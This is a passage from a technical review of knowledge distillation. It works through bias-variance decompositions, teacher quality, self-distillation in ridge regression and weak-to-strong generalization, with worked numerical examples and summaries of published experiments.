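The result also depends on the factor α. For a WRN-40-1 student, standard distillation gave 73.54%, while weighted distillation gave 73.67% with α = 1 and 74.48% with α = 2.25. Zhou and colleagues varied α only for weighted losses, so part of the improvement may come from giving distillation more weight overall.

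### Why gradient counts do not measure variance

Counting regularization samples by their gradients doesn't measure variance, because the count describes one student during one training run and variance depends on how predictions differ across many students. Suppose every teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and every student gives it 0.9. At temperature 1, every example is a regularization sample, but the variance is zero because the students are identical. If instead half of the students give the true class 0.2 and the other half 0.6, there are no regularization samples, but with two classes the variance is 0.092.

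The counts also come from training images, while bias and variance describe errors on new images. Even if Assumption 1 holds for the whole training procedure, the part of the loss that opposes the label may not reduce variance on each example.

The gradient variance that Hinton and colleagues discussed is also different from the variance of predictions across training sets. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) shows that, for linear and deep linear models, distillation can reduce gradient variance by an amount that depends on the teacher. This can help training settle closer to its solution. But if training eventually reaches the same solution with or without this reduction, the variance of the final predictions across training sets does not change.

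### A crossed experiment

A direct test would train several teachers, draw several student datasets, and train a student on every combination. Suppose there are two equally likely teachers and two equally likely datasets, and the students give the true class of a test image these probabilities:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
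| Mean | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

For this probability, the total variance under squared loss is 0.015. By the law of total variance, 0.010 of it comes from the difference between the teachers' means and 0.005 from differences between datasets within each teacher. Of that 0.005, the difference between the dataset means, 0.75 and 0.65, contributes 0.0025. The other 0.0025 is an interaction, because the choice of dataset affects the probability with teacher 1 but not with teacher 2.

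Using only one teacher causes the same error as changing only the seed. The measured variance would be 0.005 on average, and the missing 0.010 of variance would appear as bias.

*Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* proves that the same calculation works for cross-entropy if we use geometric means. With two classes, the average KL divergence from each teacher's geometric mean to its students is 0.017. The average divergence from the overall geometric mean to the two teachers' means is 0.031, and the two averages add up to the total variance of 0.048.

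To test Assumption 1, the experimenter would also train networks directly on the same student datasets and compare their variance with the students' total variance. Comparing the biases would show whether distillation had raised the bias. Five teachers, five datasets and two seeds for every combination would require 50 students and 10 directly trained networks. The second seed lets the experimenter separate the effect of random initialisation from the interaction between teacher and dataset. With so few teachers, the differences between their means also contain noise from the other sources, which the experimenter would have to estimate and subtract.

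The crossed design needs teachers trained on data separate from the students' datasets. If each teacher were trained on its student's data, changing the dataset would also change the teacher. The experimenter could still measure the total variance, but not how much of the dataset's effect came through the teacher.

### The closest existing studies

No one appears to have published this crossed experiment. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, come close with a paired design, in which each teacher has its own student dataset. Their teachers are smaller than their students, the reverse of ordinary distillation. They took five separate sets of 10,000 Amazon reviews, trained a teacher on half of each set, and used that teacher to label the other half for a student, repeating this with four seeds.

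Because the teacher and the student's data change together, this design measures the total variance but cannot separate the teacher's contribution from the data's. Xu and colleagues found that bias was much larger than variance and that larger students mainly had lower bias. Replacing single teachers with an ensemble lowered the loss, mostly by reducing variance. But if all the students learned from the same ensemble, part of that drop would occur because the teacher no longer varied. The study compares students with one another and with their teachers, so it doesn't test whether distilled students vary less than directly trained ones.

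*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) splits a student's squared error exactly into bias and variance, but the variance term covers only random draws of the teacher's features.

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) change one source of randomness at a time. They add noise to a teacher's outputs, perturb the student's initial weights, or resample the student's training data, and measure how much the resulting students differ. In linear regression, the variance between students is proportional to the variance of the noise in the teacher's outputs, and averaging k noisy responses from the teacher divides the variance between students by k. When they fine-tuned a small language model on a larger one's answers, slight changes to the small model's initial weights substantially increased the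 variance between students, whereas small feed-forward networks were largely unaffected. Changing one source at a time cannot reveal how the sources interact, and noise in one teacher's outputs is different from the variation between separately trained teachers.

Their resampling experiment offers some support for Assumption 1. With small samples, neural networks trained on a teacher's labels varied less than networks trained on the true labels. But one fixed teacher supplied all the labels, so the comparison leaves out any variance from the teacher. For linear regression, Cui and Pei prove that if the teacher is an ordinary least-squares fit, every resampled student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. The measured variance is then zero, even though a new teacher would change every student.

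## How do the teacher's own bias and variance affect the student?

A teacher learns from a finite sample, so its probabilities are not exactly right and would change with a new training set. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) treat the teacher as an estimator of the Bayes class probabilities and work out how its bias and variance affect the loss the student minimises.

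### A perfect teacher

Suppose the student is fixed and the teacher knows the true probabilities. At input x, let p_c be the true probability of class c, and let ℓ_c be the student's loss if c is the true class. The training loss is ℓ_y with an ordinary label y, and the weighted average Σ p_c ℓ_c with the perfect teacher.

Both have the same expected value, because the average of ℓ_y over possible labels is exactly Σ p_c ℓ_c. For the variance, the law of total variance gives

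Var(ℓ_y) = Var(Σ p_c ℓ_c) + E_x[Var(ℓ_y | x)].

The first term on the right is the variance of the loss under the perfect teacher, which comes only from the choice of input. The other term is the extra variance from drawing a label, and it can't be negative. Averaging over N independent training examples divides every term by N, so the result also holds for the whole training loss. The variances are equal only if, at every input, all the classes that can occur give the same loss. Menon and colleagues prove the result with Jensen's inequality, and Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, point out that it follows directly from the law of total variance.

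Suppose two classes have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at some input, and the student's losses on them are 0.2 and 1.5. The perfect teacher always gives a loss of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.59. A sampled label gives a loss of either 0.2 or 1.5, with the same mean of 0.59 but a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 1.3² = 0.3549.

This is the variance of the training loss for a student chosen in advance, not the variance of predictions across training sets. Adding a random number that doesn't depend on the student to each example's loss would make the training loss more variable, but each training set would still produce the same student as before, so the variance of predictions wouldn't change.

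Training depends on the differences in loss between candidate students. The law of total variance applies to these differences too, so a perfect teacher makes the comparison between any two fixed students less noisy. How much this stabilises the trained student depends on the model and how it is trained.

Menon and colleagues tested a perfect teacher, which provides the true class probabilities, on artificial data with two overlapping Gaussian classes in ten dimensions, where the best possible classifier is right about 79% of the time. They trained logistic regression on between 5 and 500 points, using either sampled labels or the true probabilities, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Training on the true probabilities gave noticeably higher accuracy with few training points, and the gap narrowed as the number grew. In a related test, the benefit was larger when the classes were closer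 together, which makes the labels noisier.

This problem is unusually favourable to distillation. The true log-odds are a linear function of the ten features, so ten linearly independent inputs with exact probabilities determine all ten weights. A student without regularization or an intercept would then recover the true classifier from every such training set, and its predictions would have zero variance. Here the lower loss variance comes with lower prediction variance only because the student can represent the true log-odds exactly.

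### An imperfect teacher

A real teacher gives probabilities t instead of p. Let R be a fixed student's expected loss on new examples, and let R̂ be its average loss on N training inputs labelled by the teacher. Assume for now that the teacher is fixed and learned from separate data. The mean square of any random quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Applying this to R̂ − R gives

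E[(R̂ − R)²] = (1/N) · Var(t · ℓ) + (E_x[(t − p) · ℓ])²,

where t · ℓ means Σ t_c ℓ_c. The sampling term, with the factor 1/N, reflects which inputs happen to be in the training set. The remaining term comes from the teacher's errors and does not shrink as N grows.

To bound the teacher's term, use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |(t − p) · ℓ| ≤ ‖t − p‖ · ‖ℓ‖. If there are C classes and no loss exceeds M, then ‖ℓ‖² is at most CM², and the teacher's term is at most CM² · E_x‖t − p‖². Now let the teacher's training set vary too, and let t̄ be the teachers' mean prediction at each input. The squared-loss decomposition then splits the teacher's expected squared error:

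E[(R̂ − R)²] ≤ (1/N) · E_T[Var(t · ℓ)] + CM² · E_x[‖t̄ − p‖² + E_T‖t − t̄‖²].

E_T denotes the average over teachers, and the last bracket contains the teacher's bias and variance. In their appendix, Menon and colleagues write this split as an average over inputs, but the split then fails when the true probabilities differ between inputs. Averaging over teachers at each input fixes this.

When a student has only one teacher, the teacher's variance acts like a bias because the same teacher labels every input. Collecting more inputs reduces the sampling term but does not remove the teacher's errors.

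The derivation requires the teacher and student to have separate training samples. That is realistic when a teacher labels a large pool of new images, but in ordinary distillation both models usually learn from the same data. A teacher that has memorised its training labels would then give the student labels almost as noisy as the originals. As a remedy, Menon and colleagues suggest "cross-fitting", in which each part of the dataset gets its soft labels from a teacher trained on the other parts.

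The loss must also have an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks unless regularization keeps the student's probabilities away from zero. The result is only an upper bound, so a teacher with a large squared error can still produce a good student. The bound also does not account for cases where the teacher's errors on different inputs cancel out.

### How many labels is a teacher worth?

In the example with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, suppose a fixed teacher gives 0.8 and 0.2. The student's loss is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.46. This is 0.13 too low, for a squared error of 0.0169. (The general bound, with C = 2 and M = 1.5, allows up to 0.09, which is more than five times as much.)

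Averaging N sampled labels for the same input gives an expected squared error of 0.3549/N. The teacher's error is therefore lower than this when N is 20 or less, equal when N is 21, and higher when N is larger.

The student's losses don't affect this break-even point. With two classes, the factor 1.3² appears in both errors and cancels, so the break-even number is the variance of a label divided by the teacher's squared error in the probability, which here is 0.21/0.01 = 21. Soft labels are most valuable where the true class is uncertain. If the true probability were 0.99 and the teacher were again wrong by 0.1, the ratio would be 0.0099/0.01, and a single label would be slightly better than the teacher.

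Teacher variance can harm the student as much as teacher bias. Suppose half of all teachers give the first class a probability of 0.6 and the other half give it 0.8. Their mean of 0.7 is correct, but the expected squared error in the loss is still 0.0169. Averaging two independent teachers of this kind halves that error. If all teachers gave 0.8, the error would be the same size, but averaging wouldn't reduce it because it would come entirely from bias.

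A student can also combine the teacher with the labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Bayesian version of distillation that treats the teacher's prediction as prior information. The prior has the same effect as extra labels divided among the classes in the proportions the teacher predicts. In the example, the best number of extra labels is 21, however many real labels there are. With 21 real labels, the combination has an expected squared error of 0.0085, half that of the teacher or the labels alone. Cui and Pei suggest a related approach for students whose outputs are random. They weight the teacher and student according to their variances, which halves the variance when the two variances are equal.

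### Accurate teachers and good probabilities

The bound depends on the teacher's probabilities, while the teacher's accuracy depends only on which class has the highest one. Menon and colleagues separated the two on their Gaussian data by distorting the true probabilities, for example from 0.7 to 0.58 or 0.82, without changing the most likely class. All the teachers were equally accurate, but the students did best with undistorted probabilities, and the students' accuracy closely tracked the teacher's squared error.

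Another experiment varied teacher bias and variance directly. Moving the true probabilities toward 0.5 added bias, while adding random noise to the scores mainly added variance. Different combinations could produce the same squared error, and teachers with lower squared error generally had better students. A further experiment used decision trees trained on a checkerboard pattern. Deeper trees can represent the pattern better but change more between training sets. Teachers of depth 6 had the lowest squared error, and their students, all of depth 4, ranked the test points best.

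Menon and colleagues trained ResNet teachers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their cross-entropy and calibration error on test images rose. The 14-layer teacher had the best probability estimates and produced the most accurate student. The difference in depth could also explain this result, since a small student may be less able to imitate a much deeper teacher, so they repeated the test with 14- and 20-layer students and found the same general trend.

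They describe the 14-layer teacher as the best balance between bias and variance, but they did not measure the two separately. The cross-entropy of one trained teacher combines noise, bias and variance. The experiment therefore supports the link between good probabilities and good students, but it does not show which part of the teacher's error grew with depth.

Adjusting the temperature can improve a teacher's probabilities without retraining. When Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer ResNet into a 14-layer one, a temperature of 2 gave the teacher its lowest squared error on test labels, while a slightly higher temperature of 3 gave the best student. In their account, only the teacher's probabilities need softening, whereas Hinton and colleagues soften the student's too. Zheng and Yang show that leaving the student's probabilities unsoftened is equivalent to adding a term to standard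 distillation that rewards less confident predictions, and they report that this improves accuracy.

*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares 17 pretrained teachers and finds that student accuracy correlates more strongly with the teacher's calibration error than with its accuracy. But good calibration alone does not make a teacher useful. Suppose the first class has a true probability of 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the rest. A teacher that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help a student tell the inputs apart. A slightly overconfident teacher that gives 0.95 on the first half and 0.05 on the rest is far more useful.

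### Noise in the gradient

Soft labels also affect the noise in each training step. For a two-class student with a single score, the gradient is again the predicted probability minus the target. Once the student predicts the true probability of 0.7, a sampled label still gives a gradient of −0.3 or 0.7, with a mean square of 0.21. A perfect teacher gives a gradient of zero. Teachers that randomly give probabilities of 0.6 or 0.8 produce gradients of 0.1 or −0.1, with a mean square of 0.01.

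Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, analyse what this does to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few random examples at a time. They assume that the student can represent the true probabilities and that the loss satisfies a relaxed form of convexity. After k steps, the expected squared distance from the best weights is at most

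(1 − αμ)^k · D₀ + (2α/μ) · σ².

Here α is the step size, μ measures the curvature of the loss, D₀ is the initial squared distance, and σ² is the mean squared gradient at the best weights. The first term shrinks toward zero as training continues, but the second remains. With a perfect teacher, σ² is zero, so the student converges to the best weights instead of hovering around them.

Morad and colleagues model an imperfect teacher's errors as random noise that averages to zero, which leaves out teacher bias. A real teacher also makes the same error each time it labels the same image, so repeated passes through the data do not average that error away.

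Safaryan and colleagues include this bias in their analysis of self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same architecture. If the teacher has weight w in the loss and the labels have weight 1 − w, the gradient for a linear model is

∇f(student) − w · ∇f(teacher),

with both gradients computed on the same example. Both contain the same label noise, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of it.

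Suppose the student estimates a single average by squared loss. The labels average 0.7 with a variance of 0.21, and the teacher's estimate is 0.8. With a weight of w = 0.5 on the teacher's estimate, the noise variance in the gradient falls to a quarter, but the student converges to 0.75 instead of 0.7. With w = 1, there is no noise, but the student copies the teacher's full error. The best weight balances noise against bias, so it removes only part of the noise.

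Safaryan and colleagues derive how much of the long-run error term in their bound remains at the best weight:

1 − ρ²(1 − β)/(1 + β/γ).

The step size is γ, and ρ is the correlation between the teacher's gradients and those of the best model. β is the teacher's squared average gradient divided by its mean squared gradient, and is zero for a teacher at the optimum. In the example, ρ is 1 and β is 0.045. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the best weight from 0.66 to 0.17 and raises the share of the term that remains from 34% to 83%, because smaller steps already average out much of the noise.

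They tested this with linear classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained ResNet-50, using batches of 10 images for 100 passes through the data. With a teacher trained by the same method, an intermediate weight gave the lowest training loss, and on CIFAR-10 the best weight was 0.4. With a nearly optimal teacher, weights close to 1 were best. Adding a correction that removed the bias lowered the training loss further but left the gradient variance about the same, so gradient variance alone did not determine even the training loss.

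Morad and colleagues tested Bayesian teachers, which average the predictions of many networks drawn from a distribution over weights. Such averages tend to be better calibrated than the output of a single network. Some teachers learned this distribution during training. Others used the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of a network that is already trained. The experiments covered 12 pairs of teacher and student on CIFAR-100, with six combinations of temperature and loss weight for each and five runs per combination. These are the mean accuracies at the best combination for four of the pairs, with the teacher's accuracy before the slash and the student's after it:

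| Teacher and student | Ordinary teacher | Bayesian training | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to WRN-16-2 | 75.41 / 69.36 | 75.67 / 73.63 | 74.83 / 72.52 |
| VGG-13 to WRN-40-1 | 74.46 / 67.90 | 74.72 / 71.37 | 73.95 / 70.87 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 | 73.23 / 75.92 | 74.61 / 76.92 | 72.72 / 76.30 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-34 | 75.41 / 76.82 | 75.67 / 77.63 | 74.83 / 76.23 |

Teachers with Bayesian training improved the student in all 12 pairs, by 0.81 to 4.27 points. Laplace teachers improved the student in 11 of 12 pairs, even though every one was less accurate than the ordinary teacher it came from. Training teachers with squared error instead of cross-entropy, another attempt to obtain better probabilities, produced worse students, even in the ResNet-18 pair, where the teacher itself was more accurate.

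Test accuracy also fluctuated up to 30% less for students of Bayesian teachers over the last 50 passes through the data. This is variation within a training run, not between training sets.

### From a less noisy loss to a more accurate student

Zheng and Yang object that Menon and colleagues never explain why minimising the distilled loss should raise accuracy. Fang and colleagues likewise call the analysis "primarily a risk-based view" that does not fully describe how the teacher's information enters the student's learning.

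A less noisy teacher can lead to a better choice between two students without improving accuracy. Student F has the earlier losses of 0.2 and 1.5 on the two classes, and student G has losses of 0.4 and 1.1. With true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their expected losses are 0.59 and 0.61, so F correctly has the lower loss under a perfect teacher. With a single sampled label, G has the lower loss 30% of the time. Both students predict the first class, so choosing F over G doesn't change accuracy.

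The size of the teacher's error also doesn't determine the choice between F and G. Teachers that give the first class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 are equally far from the true probability, but the 0.8 teacher favours F and the 0.6 teacher favours G.

Zheng and Yang's own answer relies on an earlier result that the expected cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error rate. With natural logarithms, this holds for a classifier that picks a class at random according to its probabilities. For one that always picks the most likely class, the bound is the expected cross-entropy divided by log 2, because the true class has a probability of at most one half whenever the classifier is wrong. For student F, this bound is 0.59/0.693 = 0.85, while the actual error rate is 0.30. The bound is so loose that lowering it may not lower the error rate.

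Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, address the restriction to a fixed student. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of the best-matching model in a class can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the training examples. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test loss for every model in the class, including the one that training selects. They prove that soft labels cannot raise this complexity if the teachers' average prediction equals the true probabilities. This assumption excludes teacher bias, for which they define a separate term. Their definition also treats the labelled examples as independent, but one teacher's errors on similar images are likely to be related.

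Xie and colleagues instead locate the benefit in the speed of training, since distilled and directly trained students converge to the same weights in their generalized linear models. They analyse the average of the weights over the steps of stochastic gradient descent. If each step uses a new example, the covariance of this average after k steps is approximately

H⁻¹CH⁻¹/k,

where H is the curvature of the loss and C is the covariance of the gradient noise, both at the final weights. Distillation leaves H unchanged and removes the label variance from C. The distilled student therefore tends to be closer to the shared solution after the same number of steps, and the advantage grows with the noise in the labels.

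Their experimental results are consistent with this. On Fashion-MNIST, the teacher used all the principal components of each image, and the students used 100, 300 or 500 of them. At every size, the distilled students approached their final weights in fewer steps. Xie and colleagues also distilled the language model GPT-2 medium into GPT-2 small, on text they had sorted by how uncertain a model was about each next token. Distillation reached the same validation loss in fewer steps on every subset, and saved the most steps on the least predictable text. They also cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which students with enough data did no better with a well-chosen teacher than with ordinary labels.

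Results differ on whether distillation improves the final model or only speeds up training, largely because they assume different training data for the teacher. Menon and colleagues assume a teacher trained on separate data. Such a teacher can supply information that the student's labels lack, which can improve the student even after it has converged. In Xie and colleagues' result for a finite dataset, the teacher is trained on the same labels as the student, so its advantage disappears at convergence.

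Less gradient noise can also lower the variance of predictions across training sets if training makes only one pass through the data. Each step then uses a new example, so gradient noise contributes directly to the differences between students trained on different samples.

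## When does a student make smaller errors than its teacher?

A student can be more accurate than its teacher even when both are the same kind of model and learn from the same data. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, shows how this happens.

### One direction

With a single input feature, ridge regression minimises Σ(yᵢ − θxᵢ)² + λθ². Let A = Σxᵢ², and let z be the ordinary least-squares estimate. The solution is sz, where s = A/(A + λ), so the penalty multiplies the estimate by a factor below 1. The teacher's predictions on the training inputs lie exactly on a line with slope sz. A student fitted to them with the same penalty multiplies that slope by s again, giving s²z.

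If the true coefficient is θ₀ and z is correct on average with variance v, the expected squared errors are

teacher: (1 − s)²θ₀² + s²v, and student: (1 − s²)²θ₀² + s⁴v.

The part with θ₀ is the bias and the part with v is the variance. In the earlier one-weight example, where θ₀ = 1 and s = 0.8, the student did better than its teacher when v = 1 and worse when v = 0.1. With θ₀ = 1, the two errors are equal when v = (1 − s)(2 + s)/(s(1 + s)), which is 0.39 for s = 0.8. The student does better whenever v is larger than this.

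Changing the penalty λ would have given a smaller error in both cases. The best factor is 1/(1 + v), which gives an error of 0.5 when v = 1, below the student's 0.539, and 0.091 when v = 0.1, below the teacher's 0.104. Since λ can produce any factor between 0 and 1, a teacher with the right penalty can match any student in a single direction.

### Several directions

With more features, the inputs vary more along some directions than others. Each direction has its own A and factor s, but all directions share one λ. Squaring the factors can produce combinations that no single λ gives.

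Suppose A is 4 in a wide direction and 1 in a narrow one, and the label noise has variance 1. The least-squares estimates then have variances of 0.25 and 1. With λ = 1, the teacher's factors are 0.8 and 0.5, and the student's are 0.64 and 0.25. A larger penalty that also gave 0.64 in the wide direction would give 0.31 in the narrow one, so the student suppresses the narrow direction more strongly. Whether this helps depends on where the signal is. The table gives the squared errors in the two coefficients, added together:

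| True coefficients (wide, narrow) | Teacher, λ = 1 | Its student | Teacher with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.450 | 0.295 | 0.324 |
| 0, 1 | 0.660 | 0.727 | 0.651 |

In the top row the student beats every possible ridge teacher, because the narrow direction contains only noise. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, credit *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* with the general result that the best student can have strictly lower risk than the best teacher. If the true coefficients were the same size in both directions, one penalty would be ideal for both, and no student could beat a teacher that used it.

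### Mixing labels and predictions

The student can also train on a mixture, with weight 1 − ξ on the labels and ξ on the teacher's predictions. Its factor in each direction is then s − ξs(1 − s). Raising the penalty changes s at the rate −s(1 − s)/λ, so the student's factor is

s + ξλ · (ds/dλ).

The mixture therefore moves the weights along a straight line, in the direction they would first move if the penalty increased. If R(λ) is the teacher's risk, the derivative of the student's risk with respect to ξ is λR′(λ) at ξ = 0. Unless R′(λ) is zero, either a small positive ξ or a small negative ξ must lower the student's risk.

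*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, 2026) proves this improvement for any squared prediction risk, including risk on test inputs from a different distribution. The best ξ has the opposite sign to R′(λ) and may fall outside [0, 1]. In the one-direction example, it is 1.9 when v = 1 and −0.68 when v = 0.1. In the second case the teacher has already shrunk too much, so the negative ξ pushes the targets away from the teacher's predictions.

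At the teacher's best penalty, the slope is zero and a student with the same penalty does no better than the teacher. The successful student in the table learned from a teacher whose penalty was 1, below the best value of about 2.55.

A related method labels fresh inputs with the teacher, trains a student on them, and mixes the two models' predictions. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that the best mixture beats the teacher for almost every pair of penalties. But at fixed penalties, more unlabelled data can make the mixture worse. Working out the best mixing weight also requires some information about the truth beyond the teacher's outputs and the fresh inputs.

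### Repeating the process

Each further round of pure self-distillation applies the factor s again. In the wide-signal example, the teacher's error is 0.450 and the next three generations have errors of 0.295, 0.319 and 0.394. After the first round, which mostly removes noise, further rounds mostly remove signal, since the wide direction's factor has fallen to 0.41 by the last generation.

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) shows that, for nonlinear functions, each round of self-distillation further limits the basis functions available to represent the solution. According to Mobahi, a few rounds may therefore reduce overfitting, while more rounds can cause underfitting. *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts* derives the same U-shaped risk curve, gives a form of cross-validation that estimates when to stop, and finds the pattern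 in neural networks as well.

Pareek and colleagues give each round its own mixing weight, which makes repetition much more effective. Two rounds with weights of −1.25 and 5.33 would turn the factors 0.8 and 0.5 into 0.8 and 0, which are ideal for the wide-signal example and cut its error to 0.20. In linear regression with d input dimensions, Pareek and colleagues prove that several rounds can reduce the excess risk by a factor as large as d compared with one round. On real regression datasets, they reduced the squared error by up to 47%.

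However, the ideal weights depend on where the signal lies, which the experimenter has to estimate. Gains in neural networks have been more modest. Pareek and colleagues cite an experiment by Furlanello and colleagues in which test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 18.25% to 17.61%, 17.22% and 16.59% over three rounds.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large pre-trained student learns from a smaller teacher's labels and outperforms it. Xu and colleagues explain this with a bias-variance decomposition for Bregman divergences, the family that includes squared error and KL divergence. Let g be the true, noise-free output at a test input, and let T and S be the teacher's and student's predictions there. Their theorem states that

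E[D(g, S)] ≤ E[D(g, T)] − E[D(S, T)] + ε,

where the averages run over teachers, students and test inputs together. The term E[D(S, T)] is the "misfit", the average disagreement between student and teacher.

For squared error, we can derive the result by expanding the teacher's error around the student:

E‖g − T‖² = E‖g − S‖² + E‖S − T‖² + 2E[(g − S) · (S − T)].

Many different teachers could have led to the same student. Let m be their average prediction. Averaging over these teachers replaces T by m in the last term, which then vanishes if S = m. Otherwise, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the term's absolute value by ε = 2√(E‖g − S‖²) · √(E‖S − m‖²). Earlier results required the set of possible students to be convex, which is not true of neural classifiers. Xu and colleagues assume neither convexity nor that some student can represent the truth.

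For example, suppose the truth is 0.7, half the teachers predict 0.8, the others predict 1.0, and every student predicts the average, 0.9. The teachers' expected squared error is 0.05, the misfit is 0.01, and the student's squared error is 0.04.

For cross-entropy, the matching condition as Xu and colleagues state it is too strict. It requires the student's probabilities to equal the raw geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, which adds up to less than 1 whenever the teachers disagree. Matching the normalised geometric mean is enough, because g and S both add up to 1 and the normalising constant cancels in the last term. If the teachers give the true class a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, a student that gives it 0.75 has a loss of 0.288, compared with the teachers' average of 0.399.

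In both examples the student removes variance and keeps all of the teachers' bias. This is true whenever S = m, because averaging m over students gives the teachers' mean prediction. In an experiment on Amazon reviews, Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 to supervise its three larger versions, and Qwen-1.8B to supervise Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. Bias dominated, but it fell as the student grew. If every student had matched its average teacher, they would all have had the teacher's bias, whatever their size, so the fall must come from students that depart from S = m. The theorem allows for such departures through ε, but doesn't explain why they should reduce bias.

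Xu and colleagues also prove that a large enough student approaches its average teacher in one ridge-regression example. The teacher's weights have variance B in each of d dimensions, and the student is trained on n < d labelled inputs. As the student's width grows much faster than d, the misfit approaches B(1 − n/d) and ε approaches zero. But in this example, the length of the teacher's average weight vector stays bounded and the inputs are scaled down as d grows, so the average teacher's predictions shrink to zero and only noise is left. A model that always predicted zero would do better, with a gain of B.

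They propose using reverse cross-entropy when the teacher is uncertain. This loss swaps the roles of the teacher's and student's distributions, so it is linear in the student's probabilities. With two classes, the student minimises it by putting full confidence in the class the teacher rates more likely, even if the teacher gives that class a probability of only 0.51. Uncertain labels therefore still provide a strong training signal, but the signal ignores how uncertain the teacher was. Using reverse cross-entropy for the least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons on two datasets of human and AI preferences, by 0.03 to 3.17 points.

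### Which differences between features help

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study the opposite case, where variance dominates. They treat fine-tuning as linear regression on fixed, pre-trained features. The teacher uses d_T feature dimensions and learns from n noisy labels, while the student uses d_S dimensions and learns from N inputs that the teacher has labelled. The overlap d_O measures how many dimensions the two sets of features share. If the label noise has variance σ² and the features are Gaussian, the variances are exactly

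teacher: σ²d_T/(n − d_T − 1), and student: σ²[d_O + (d_S/N)(d_T − d_O)]/(n − d_T − 1).

Each of the teacher's dimensions contributes equally to the teacher's variance. The student reproduces the teacher's errors in the d_O dimensions they share. Errors in the teacher's other dimensions act like random label noise, and because the student fits d_S weights to N examples, it picks up only a fraction d_S/N of that noise.

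Dong and colleagues simulated a teacher with 200 dimensions and a student with 100. For those sizes, with n = 401, the formulas give the following variances as multiples of σ²:

| Model | N = 1,000 | Unlimited N |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Student, overlap 90 | 0.505 | 0.450 |
| Student, overlap 10 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| Strong model trained directly on the n labels | 0.333 | 0.333 |

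Both students have lower variance than the teacher, but only the one with little overlap improves on direct training, and the simulations showed the same pattern. But when Dong and colleagues reduced the label noise until it was comparable to the models' approximation errors, the student could fail to improve even on its teacher. The formula covers only variance, calculated with the training inputs held constant (fixed design). Their upper bound on the student's bias is the teacher's bias plus the student's own approximation error.

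Another experiment used CLIP, an image model, as the student and five ResNets as teachers to estimate people's ages from photographs. The student tended to recover more of the gap between the teacher and a fully trained strong model when the overlap was a smaller share of the teacher's dimensions. Adding noise to the training labels further increased the share of the gap recovered, as we would expect if the benefit comes from reducing variance.

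Feature differences can also increase the student's error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student fails to learn whatever it could have represented but the teacher could not. For example, a target may depend on three independent features of unit variance, with true coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.5. The teacher uses features 1 and 2, and the student uses 2 and 3. Trained directly on unlimited data, the student misses only feature 1 and has a squared error of 1. Trained on the teacher's predictions, it also learns nothing about feature 3, so its error is 1.25, and more data cannot remove the extra 0.25.

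This doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues, because the two results concern different features. The student can filter out the teacher's noise when the teacher has features that the student lacks, but any signal in features that only the student has is wasted. Dong and colleagues assume that both models can represent the target almost perfectly, which makes the wasted signal negligible.

### Filtering by stopping early

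Even when a student has the same features as its teacher, it can filter out noise by stopping training early. Wu and colleagues analyse students trained by stochastic gradient descent, which learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. With a constant step size, the fraction learned along a direction is about 1 − exp(−aτ), where a is the variance of the inputs along that direction and τ is the step size times the number of steps.

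Suppose a is 1 in a wide direction and 0.01 in a narrow one. At τ = 5, the student has learned 99% of the teacher's coefficient in the wide direction and 5% in the narrow one. It inherits about 99% of the teacher's squared error in the first and 0.2% in the second. At τ = 500, it has copied almost all of the error in both. Using more data does no harm as long as the step size shrinks enough to keep τ small.

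Wu and colleagues prove that a student with enough teacher-labelled data has a smaller error than its teacher on average, assuming that both models can represent the true function and that this function lies entirely in the leading directions. The bottom row of the ridge table violated the second assumption because the signal was in the narrow direction, and filtering made the student worse. In their calculations for linear regression, the student's error was lowest partway through training.

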